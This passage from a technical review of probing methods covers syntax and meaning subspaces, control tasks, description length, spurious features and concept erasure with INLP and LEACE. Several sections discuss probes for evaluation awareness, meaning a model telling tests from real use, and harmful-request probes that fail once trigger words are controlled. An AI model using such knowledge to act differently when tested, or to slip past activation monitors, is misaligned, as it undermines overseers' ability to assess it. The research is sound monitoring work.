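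| Map (Pythia-410M) | Syntax, top 1 | Syntax, top 5 | Syntax, top 10 | Meaning, top 1 | Meaning, top 5 | Meaning, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Invertible | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Most of the improvement comes from allowing rotation, as expected in a residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Allowing the subspaces to meet at other angles added little in this model. It added more in GPT-2 XL, where the top-1 score for meaning rose from 0.48 to 0.79.

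These tests show that each block is better than the other at its own task, but not what happens to the model when a block is missing. The study's abstract describes syntax and semantics as dissociating "under subspace ablation", but the researchers removed subspaces only from the recurrent networks while they were running. For language models, they compared sentences only by retrieval, and they name tests of behaviour as a natural next step.

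Retrieval also doesn't show what the third block contains. If it holds enough syntax for the model to use, removing the syntax block might change nothing. In the motion-and-colour networks, removing the equivalent of the third block lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87% to about 72%, so that block contained more than noise.

Shared vocabulary may explain part of the success. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often have many words in common, which makes the meaning test easier. They find the syntax block's results more impressive, because sentences with matching grammar seldom have the same word in the same position. But they averaged each sentence's vectors over all its tokens, so position matters less. Their example matches include "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting". A block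 that detected only words such as "through", "their" and "when" could match these without representing how the words fit together.

Some outside evidence suggests that the blocks contain different information. Saha and colleagues used them to predict activity in the brain's language areas. The meaning block predicted it better than the syntax block, and the original, undivided vectors predicted it best.

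### Does the map find the separation or create it?

A trained map with so much freedom might produce two distinct blocks from almost anything. The blocks cannot overlap because each loss trains its own coordinates, and they are perpendicular because the map is orthogonal. As the researchers say, the method therefore guarantees the geometric separation. The evidence that syntax and meaning occupy separate subspaces comes from how selectively the blocks work on new sentences.

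Separating two features is especially easy when the map only has to be invertible. If a model writes the features along any two directions that are not parallel, some invertible map sends one to the first coordinate and the other to the second. Such a separation shows that linear probes can read each feature without interference from the other, but not that the model stores them separately.

Separation is easier to achieve when the map may stretch the space more. A map's condition number is the ratio between the most and the least it stretches any direction. To make two directions at an angle $\theta$ perpendicular, a map needs a condition number of at least $\cot(\theta/2)$, which is 2 for directions with a cosine of 0.6. In experiments with an image model, some of Saha and colleagues' maps had condition numbers of around 10,000, enough to make directions about 0.01 degrees apart perpendicular.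 Separation also appeared with much less stretching, and the orthogonal maps, which do not stretch the space at all, did nearly as well on Pythia-410M.

Several controls show that the method does not separate everything:

- In the motion-and-colour networks, trained maps reached an average index of 0.26. Random maps with the same amount of stretching reached 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled targets reached 0.01.
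- In the image model, maps separated the content of a picture from its artistic style, but scores fell to about chance when the researchers shuffled the labels.
- The method failed to separate the exact content of a picture from its category, as it should, since the content determines the category.
- In recurrent networks trained on many tasks, it separated unrelated tasks but not tasks that shared a computation.

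None of these controls used a language model. They make it unlikely that the separation is entirely an artifact of the maps for syntax and meaning, particularly since the test and training sentences came from different sources, but they do not rule out that the maps relied on shared words. Repeating the experiment on static word embeddings or an untrained transformer would show how much of the separation requires the model's own processing.

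### Single neurons and subspaces

The failure of permutations might seem to conflict with claims from late 2026 that individual neurons are mostly interpretable. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

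Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata judged about 70% of 500 randomly sampled GPT-2 XL neurons to have one main meaning. Saha and colleagues tested the same model, but the best permutation of coordinates scored almost exactly zero for both syntax and meaning.

The two results concern different units. Cammarata's 307,200 neurons are the hidden units of the MLPs, 6,400 in each of 48 layers, whereas Saha and colleagues permuted the 1,600 coordinates of a layer's output vector. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, so rotating those units would change what the network computes. This creates pressure during training for single units to be meaningful, which is absent in the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can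 be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

Each MLP neuron writes to the residual stream along its own fixed direction. If a neuron represents a single feature, a linear probe could find that feature in the stream, even though it is spread over many coordinates. A model can therefore have interpretable neurons but uninterpretable residual stream coordinates.

Whether a neuron has a single meaning depends on how "single meaning" is defined. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines it too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7%, the share of neurons that Cammarata's team could interpret in 2023, is not a like-for-like comparison.

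The answer would not settle the question about syntax and meaning, as one of Cammarata's own examples shows. A language neuron responds to the letters "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself". Cammarata counts these as offshoots of one central job, but "iy" is a spelling pattern and "do it yourself" is a phrase with a meaning. A neuron can therefore have a single job by this standard and still combine form with meaning. A direct test would train the permutation map on MLP neurons instead of the residual stream and check whether some neurons respond to syntax and others to meaning.

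## Does high accuracy reflect the model or the probe?

A trained map can create a separation that the model did not have. A trained probe's accuracy is similarly hard to attribute to the model alone, because it depends on the activations, what the probe learned from its training data, and how the researcher chose the labelled examples. Researchers have developed separate tests for these influences, and have disagreed about whether a good probe should be weak or strong.

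### Control tasks

A probe that labels 97% of words with the right part of speech may have found directions that distinguish nouns from verbs, or it may have memorised the tags of thousands of individual words. Cover's result rules out training accuracy as evidence, and testing on held-out sentences does not fully solve the problem if they share most of their words with the training sentences.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurately a probe can predict tags by memorising words. They gave each distinct word form one random tag from the 45 used in the real part-of-speech task, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. For example, "Keys" might always be tagged as an adverb and "boy" as a preposition. These tags follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag, and has to guess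 for words missing from the training data. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of the recurrent model ELMo. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
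| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large MLP raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the large MLP has more than a million, but the real task requires few of them, since an MLP with 10 hidden units does almost as well as one with 1,000. Weight decay and smaller training sets could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

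Selectivity measures what a probe could have memorised, which may differ from what it did. Low selectivity means that memorisation could explain a probe's accuracy, but a selectivity of 4.5 does not prove that the large MLP solved the real task by recalling words. Similarly, a selectivity of 26 does not mean that grammar accounts for 26 of the linear probe's 97.2 points.

Low selectivity can also be worth accepting. Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency links, which arbitrarily assigns each word type to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word. An MLP found 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the arbitrary ones. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, was more selective but found only 89.0% of the real links. The simpler probe may therefore be unable to extract some information about the dependency tree.

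The control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. With the same linear probe, it was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second, where word identity is harder to read. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy on the real labels, 97.2% against 96.6%, may therefore come from easier access to word identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that control tasks wrongly assume that the activations cannot help with random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74% on random tags, although other tests suggested that the probe contributed little.

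Belinkov notes that control tasks suit features of words better than features of sentences. Most sentences occur only once, so a random label assigned to a sentence would rarely repeat. Other repeated structure can sometimes replace word types in a control task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone.

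One of Sadeghi and Becker's controls gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so that only position could help predict the label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control on AUC, a ranking score that is 0.5 for guessing. The average difference was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

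### Untrained models

Another check is to run the same probe on a model with random weights. Probes on such models often score surprisingly well. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's context-free word vectors as input, only 0.3 points lower than on ELMo's trained second layer.

Layers with random weights preserve information about a word's identity. Multiplying vectors by a large random matrix roughly preserves the distances between them, so occurrences of "keys" stay close together and apart from occurrences of "boy". In a transformer, the residual stream also carries the embedding forward. A probe can therefore predict part of speech with little information beyond the word's identity.

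The gap between trained and untrained models is usually larger in transformers. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tested models with fully random weights and models with random layers above trained embeddings. Both clearly beat the majority-class baseline but fell far short of the trained models, and most of their success came from word identity. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched single coordinates for features in newer models and reported scores of 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 after training. Probes can partly read even sentiment from an untrained model. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) found that linear probes on a random GPT-2 averaged 57.8% and reached 76% at best, so an untrained baseline should be reported as a range.

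A trained model can have learned something even if a probe is equally accurate on an untrained one. The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, so a probe that was equally accurate there must have relied more on other information.

Subtracting a baseline score can hide information that a layer adds to the words themselves. For example, a layer might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "walk". A probe trained on that layer would score lower than one trained on the words alone, even though the layer contains the information the words lack. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) therefore give both probes the baseline's input, a static word vector. One probe also receives the activation, and the other receives zeros in its place. The difference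 between their scores measures what the activation adds.

In RoBERTa, information about part of speech seemed to fade in the later layers when measured by ordinary subtraction. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word vector faded, while the information that depends on context remained readable much deeper in the network. Conditional probing did not change the results for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

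### The case for the strongest probe

Control tasks favour simple probes, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for using the best-performing probe available, however complex. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a label $T$ and an activation $R$,

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. No probe can have an expected log loss below $H(T\mid R)$, so subtracting a probe's loss from $H(T)$ gives at most the information the activation carries about the label. The probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. On this view, a weak probe merely underestimates this information, and asking whether the activations encode the feature or the probe has learned the task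 is a false choice.

The argument has an awkward consequence. By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a sentence $S$ can add information about its labels:

$$I(T;f(S))\le I(T;S).$$

If the model gives different sentences different vectors, as it almost certainly does, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so they contain as much information about its parts of speech as the text does. A perfect probe would therefore do equally well on BERT's activations, on those of most untrained networks and on the plain text. Its score would show how far a sentence determines its parts of speech, which is a fact about the language. Pimentel and colleagues accept this conclusion and urge researchers to define how *easily* a probe can extract information, but they don't offer a definition themselves.

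Their experiments show why ease of extraction matters. For eleven languages, they compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of static word vectors, and chose the best of 50 MLPs for each estimate. BERT appeared to hold more information about part of speech in only five languages. The largest gain, in Korean, was 8.8% of the total uncertainty. In Turkish, BERT appeared to hold 0.13 bits less than fastText. BERT's vectors also identify the word, so in theory they cannot hold less information, and the MLPs must have failed to extract all of it. For the types of dependency links, BERT added information in every language, but never more than about 12%.

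Pimentel and colleagues also object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, although knowing a language includes memorising many facts about words. Instead of using random labels, they propose comparing the activation with a simplified version of it, such as a static vector for the same word. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found this criterion and selectivity to be almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

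### Information that a given reader can use

An answer to the data-processing argument had appeared a few weeks earlier, in a paper about machine learning in general. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family of predictors $\mathcal V$, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest expected log loss any member of the family can reach,

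$$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big],$$

and the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the lowest loss possible without seeing $R$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation, as when someone with the key decrypts a message. In the earlier example of agreement errors, if all four cases are equally common, the mutual information between the activation and the error is 1 bit, but the usable information for linear probes is 0. After an MLP writes the error to its own direction, both are 1 bit.

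Hewitt and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the wrong target for probing. They treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the feature, which a researcher has to justify on other grounds. Linear probes have such a justification for the residual stream, because every attention head and MLP starts by taking a linear function of it. Lasri and colleagues' scores in bits already estimate how much information about the feature a linear probe can extract.

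Usable information does not measure how many examples a probe needs. Two features get the same score if their best linear probes have equal losses, even if a probe needs fifty examples to learn one and fifty thousand to learn the other.

### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes that effort in the measure. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and must send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Sending a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability their probe gives it, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob needs the same probe, and sending its weights would take bits too.

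Online coding avoids sending the weights. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe. Both then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ classes and blocks that end at examples $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, the total length is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

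where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

In an invented example, 800 nouns are labeled twice, once by grammatical number and once with a random label for each word type. Both labelings use two possible labels, so each would take 800 bits to encode without a probe.

| Labels sent | Examples the probe has trained on | Bits for grammatical number | Bits for random labels |
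|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 100 × 0.4 = 40 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 200 × 0.2 = 40 | 200 × 0.7 = 140 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 400 × 0.1 = 40 | 400 × 0.4 = 160 |
| All | | 220 | 490 |

Suppose both probes have a loss of 0.1 bits per label on further examples after training on all 800 nouns. The random labels still took more than twice as many bits to encode, because the probe had to learn them word by word. Accuracy measures only the end of the learning curve, whereas code length adds up the losses along the whole curve.

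Voita and Titov tested the measure on ELMo using an MLP with two hidden layers, so their figures are not for linear probes. The first number in each pair is for part-of-speech tagging, and the second is for Hewitt and Liang's control task.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
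| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, because a word's random tag stays the same in every context while its real tag sometimes changes. The code for the real tags was still much shorter. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on the word vectors with ten MLPs of different sizes and depths. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten, but their code was never shorter.

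Code length also separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. In a second set of experiments, accuracy on part of speech was 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a version with random layers above the trained word vectors, but the code for the random version was 53% longer. Another way of computing code length, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results.

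The measure still depends on the kind of probe, and its total grows with the number of examples, so lengths can be compared only on the same dataset. It also penalises a probe for memorising the vocabulary, which Pimentel and colleagues would consider part of the task.

Usable information, measured with linear probes, most closely matches a claim about linear decodability because it measures how much information the best linear probe could extract. Description length is better for deciding whether that probe would find a simple regularity or a long list of separate cases. Mutual information measures how far the text determines the label, so it helps in judging a task but can't be used to compare a model's layers.

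### Labels that correlate with something else

A simple, selective probe can still detect the wrong feature. If most of the plural nouns in a dataset come from news reports and most of the singular ones from novels, a probe that detects genre will predict grammatical number well. It would also score well on all the measures above.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can draw on another feature even when the right one is sufficient. Their theorem concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression without regularisation approaches the same solution on separable data. Consider four activations, with the target feature in the first coordinate and an unrelated one in the second:

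- positive examples at $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$
- negative examples at $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$

The first coordinate separates the classes perfectly, with a margin of 1. The direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ also separates them, with the largest possible margin, $\sqrt2$. The trained probe therefore gives both coordinates equal weight, although the second is uncorrelated with the label over the four examples. The second coordinate agrees with the label only for the two examples nearest the boundary, but that is enough for it to receive equal weight. As a result, the probe would label a new positive example at $(1,-3)$ as negative.

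A probe may even appear to detect a feature that is absent. In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and contradictions often contain negation words such as "nobody". If the labels for contradiction and negation agree in 80% of examples, a probe that detects only contradiction will be right about negation 80% of the time. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model to hide negation from a probe, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that was higher when the labels were more strongly correlated. The probe would be expected to score this well even if the model kept no information specific to negation, but the score does not prove that the information was gone.

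They propose testing the probe on the examples where the correlation breaks, here contradictions without negation and other pairs with it. If $A$ is the probe's accuracy on these examples, and $A^{*}$ is that of a clean probe trained on data in which the contradiction label never varies, the spuriousness score is

$$\left|1-\frac{A}{A^{*}}\right|.$$

Accuracies of 60% and 90% give a score of one third. The method works only for correlations the researcher has thought of and can label.

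### Format, wording and vocabulary

This problem has come up repeatedly in studies of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from real user requests. Benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, such as multiple choice. To separate the effects of layout and purpose, Devbunova had another model rewrite user requests in benchmark format, and used the opening lines of dialogues from a conversational benchmark as free-form test prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the probe classified as tests.

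| Probe's training data | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, free-form | User requests, free-form | User requests, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contrast | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe had learned the layout. Length does not explain its result, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups. The better result in the second row may not mean the problem was fixed, because that probe's training and test prompts came from the same four groups. All the free-form test prompts came from one collection of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognise that collection. Testing it on free-form prompts from another source would show whether it had.

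The wording of the examples can shape a probe as much as their layout does. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, computed difference-of-means directions for the same distinction using 36 pairs of framings around identical task text. Directions from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different framings averaged 0.37. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the framings, so a study that used one pair could have reported that the score rises with size or that it falls.

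Noël also found that the standard test prompts for this feature can be separated without a language model. A classifier given only the set of words in each prompt reached an AUC of 0.993. Noël then randomly swapped the labels within the pairs that define the direction, to measure how well a meaningless direction would score. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, partly because the published score is the largest distance from an AUC of 0.5, above or below, at any layer, and this is greater than zero even for noise. These results make the scores weak evidence that models represent being tested, though, as Noël points out, they don't show that models fail to represent it.

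Probes that detect harmful requests have similar weaknesses. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that they relied on the phrasing of instructions and on trigger words. For probes trained with one set of harmless prompts, accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 18% and 37% once the test controlled for these patterns.

### Testing on different data

Many probing datasets are built from templates such as "The … will see the …". Each template, passage or source should appear on only one side of the train/test split, for the same reason that each word form should. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) kept all trials from the same passage in the same part of the data and, for another experiment, drew training and test sentences from separate pools.

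A harder test keeps the feature but changes the kind of data. The Jabberwocky experiments did this for syntax by replacing content words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied several directions for evaluation awareness to four benchmarks. Their median AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, no better than guessing, although one direction had reached 0.93 on a single benchmark. Wang and colleagues got far better results for grammaticality. Their probes, trained on BLiMP, separated ordinary sentences from damaged copies with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98.

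When a probe fails to transfer, it may have learned the wrong feature, or the model may encode the right one along a different direction in the new data. Training a second probe on the new data helps distinguish these explanations. If the second probe succeeds with a different direction that fails on the old data, either the model has no single direction for the feature across both datasets, or each probe has learned a separate shortcut.

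Matched pairs control for confounds before training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from 16 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as either a test or a user's request, with style, length and topic matched. The matched properties cancel in the difference of means, but the words that mark the framing do not, which is why Noël's directions followed the framing even though the task text was identical. Averaging over many framings can fix this, unlike adding more tasks with the same framing. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models needs about nine framings, even on favourable assumptions.

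### A short protocol

1. **Classify the raw text first**, using only its words, length and layout. If this works as well as the probe, the surface of the text may explain the score. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with prompt length and special tokens for this reason.
2. **Split by group**, with each word, template or source entirely in training or entirely in testing. This catches probes that recognise familiar items.
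3. **Train the same probe on control labels**, attached to whatever repeats in the data, such as word types or positions. For this step alone, let the repeated items occur in both training and testing. A high score means that the probe has the capacity to memorise.
4. **Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis**, including the choice of layer. This catches scores that come from picking the best of many noisy results.
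5. **Probe several untrained copies of the model, and condition on the static word vector.** These checks catch information that the architecture or the word supplies without any learned use of context.
6. **Compare description lengths when accuracies are close.** A much longer code exposes a score that takes many examples or a complicated probe to reach.
7. **Score the examples in which the label and a suspected confound disagree.** A sharp drop means that the probe has been reading the confound.
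8. **Apply the probe, without retraining, to new wordings and new sources.** This catches confounds that nobody suspected, provided that the new data do not share them.

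## What happens when a decodable feature is removed?

A probe can pass all the checks in that protocol and still detect a feature that the model does not use. One test is to remove the feature during a run and see whether the output gets worse, but it is difficult to remove one feature completely without damaging others.

### Features that the task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, using data in which certain grammatical features could not help. To make tense useless for the task, they took a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They also trained the same kinds of models on equally large random samples of the full dataset, then probed both groups for tense on other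 sentences, in which tense varied.

For one recurrent network, the probe decoded tense with 82.8% accuracy after the network was trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% after it was trained on mixed tenses. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and object. The models were not transformers and the probe was a small nonlinear network, but the experiment shows that a probe can decode a feature that training did not reward.

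Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the same network started from random vectors and trained on the full dataset, its accuracy on tense was 61.4%, compared with 82.5% with pretrained vectors. A transformer's residual stream can also carry such information forward from the embedding.

Random starting vectors did not remove the effect entirely, since tense was still decodable above chance whether or not it had varied in training. Ravichander and colleagues therefore built an artificial task in which a recurrent network had to judge whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. Half of the strings also contained a "c" at a random position. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less information about the "c" and did the task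 equally well, so spare capacity probably explains part of the effect.

If a model writes such a feature to a direction that no later block reads, projecting out that direction will not change the output.

### Amnesic probing and nullspace projection

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. They erased a feature from BERT's activations, passed the edited activations to the rest of the model and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Their eraser was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed to remove gender bias from word vectors. It works as follows:

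1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature. With $k$ classes it has $k$ weight vectors, which form the rows of a matrix $W_1$.
2. Project the activations onto the nullspace of $W_1$, the set of vectors $x$ with $W_1x=0$. The classifier now gives every activation the same scores.
3. Train a second classifier, $W_2$, on the projected activations, and project again.
4. Continue until a new classifier does no better than the majority class. Elazar and colleagues stopped when it came within one percentage point.

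Each classifier's weight vectors are at right angles to those of the earlier classifiers. The whole series of projections therefore equals a single one,

$$P=I-\sum_i R_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the rows of $W_i$.

One round of INLP is rarely enough, because a trained classifier's direction usually differs from the difference of the class means. The extra rounds can destroy far more than necessary. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a second probe was still 68% accurate after one round. A second round would remove the only remaining dimension, although a single projection along the difference of means would have been enough.

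Any large edit might harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the output layer, which should restore the lost accuracy if the edit had removed only the chosen feature.

### What BERT lost

In the main experiment, Elazar and colleagues edited the last layer of BERT Base. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any edit. The percentages in the last two columns are its accuracy after editing.

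| Feature | Probe accuracy (majority class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, feature removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
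| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The result for coarse part of speech, with 12 tags, is the most informative. Removing this feature lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. Restoring the labels brought accuracy to 97.3%, which is higher than before the removal. Adding labels and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed, so this amounts to a full recovery.

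The result for dependency links is not very informative because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so INLP had also removed other information.

A decodable feature can be irrelevant to the final step of a model's prediction. A linear probe found phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy, 26 points above the majority class, but removing them from BERT's last layer did not lower its accuracy at predicting words. BERT may still use them earlier, since removing them at layers 5 and 7 did some damage when Elazar and colleagues masked the words.

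Hiding the words makes the test more like BERT's training. Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words, from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the". On nouns, it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a". Losing part of speech should cause this kind of confusion between word classes, so these errors are better evidence than the drop in overall accuracy.

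### The weight of six data points

Elazar and colleagues also compared the six probe accuracies with the damage from removing each feature. The rank correlation was close to zero (p = 0.87), and they concluded that a probe's accuracy does not indicate how important a feature is.

Six features are too few to establish this. A rank correlation across six points has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could miss a fairly strong relation. The coefficient also depends on the measures. Subtracting the damage from random removal raises it to about 0.58. Keeping the raw damage but scoring each probe by its gain over the majority-class baseline raises it to 0.77. Scoring by gain is arguably fairer, because the named-entity probe has the highest accuracy in the table but is only 7 points above its baseline. None of these values is significant, and the data are compatible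 with anything from no relation to a strong one.

Regardless of the correlation, phrase boundaries are a counterexample to the rule that a model uses whatever a probe can read. Belinkov contrasts this finding with a 2018 study in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a recurrent language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences that test agreement, and the researchers concluded that probes can identify features a model uses. The two conclusions are compatible because the studies examined different features, and one counterexample does not show that models ignore every decodable feature.

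### The smallest sufficient edit

The equal-means theorem implies that an edit only has to make the class means equal to erase a feature, so dozens of rounds are unnecessary. Mean projection does this by projecting out the differences between the means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared one such projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender information from word vectors. The single projection protected against linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

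LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, goes further and finds the smallest linear edit that equalises the means. Its formula can look arbitrary, but it follows in a few steps. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. Let $z$ be a label vector with a 1 for the example's class and 0 for the others, and let $C$ be the matrix of covariances between the entries of $x$ and those of $z$. Each column of $C$ is a multiple of one class mean minus the overall mean, so the means are equal exactly when $C=0$. An edit

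$$x\;\mapsto\;\mu+P(x-\mu)$$

changes $C$ to $PC$. The task is to find the $P$ with $PC=0$ that changes the activations least on average.

The first step is to whiten the activations. With $W=\Sigma^{-1/2}$, the vector $y=W(x-\mu)$ has uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 1. The original activation is $\mu+W^{-1}y$ and the edited one is $\mu+Ay$, where $A=PW^{-1}$. Because the coordinates of $y$ are uncorrelated, the average squared change is simply

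$$\mathbb{E}\lVert (A-W^{-1})y\rVert^2=\sum_{i,j}\big(A_{ij}-(W^{-1})_{ij}\big)^2 .$$

The condition $PC=0$ becomes $AWC=0$, so every row of $A$ must be at right angles to the columns of $WC$. Subject to that, each row should be as close as possible to the matching row of $W^{-1}$. The closest choice is an orthogonal projection. If $Q$ projects onto the space spanned by the columns of $WC$, then $A=W^{-1}(I-Q)$, and the edit is

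$$r(x)=x-W^{-1}\,Q\,W(x-\mu).$$

The last term, read from right to left, whitens the activation, keeps the part that varies with the label, and undoes the whitening. LEACE then subtracts the result from $x$. If some directions have no variance, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so LEACE uses a pseudoinverse instead. With two classes, the edit is the oblique projection described earlier in the discussion of separability.

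For $k$ classes, LEACE removes at most $k-1$ dimensions, because the columns of $C$ add up to zero. INLP removes up to $k$ dimensions in every round.

### Part of speech, layer by layer

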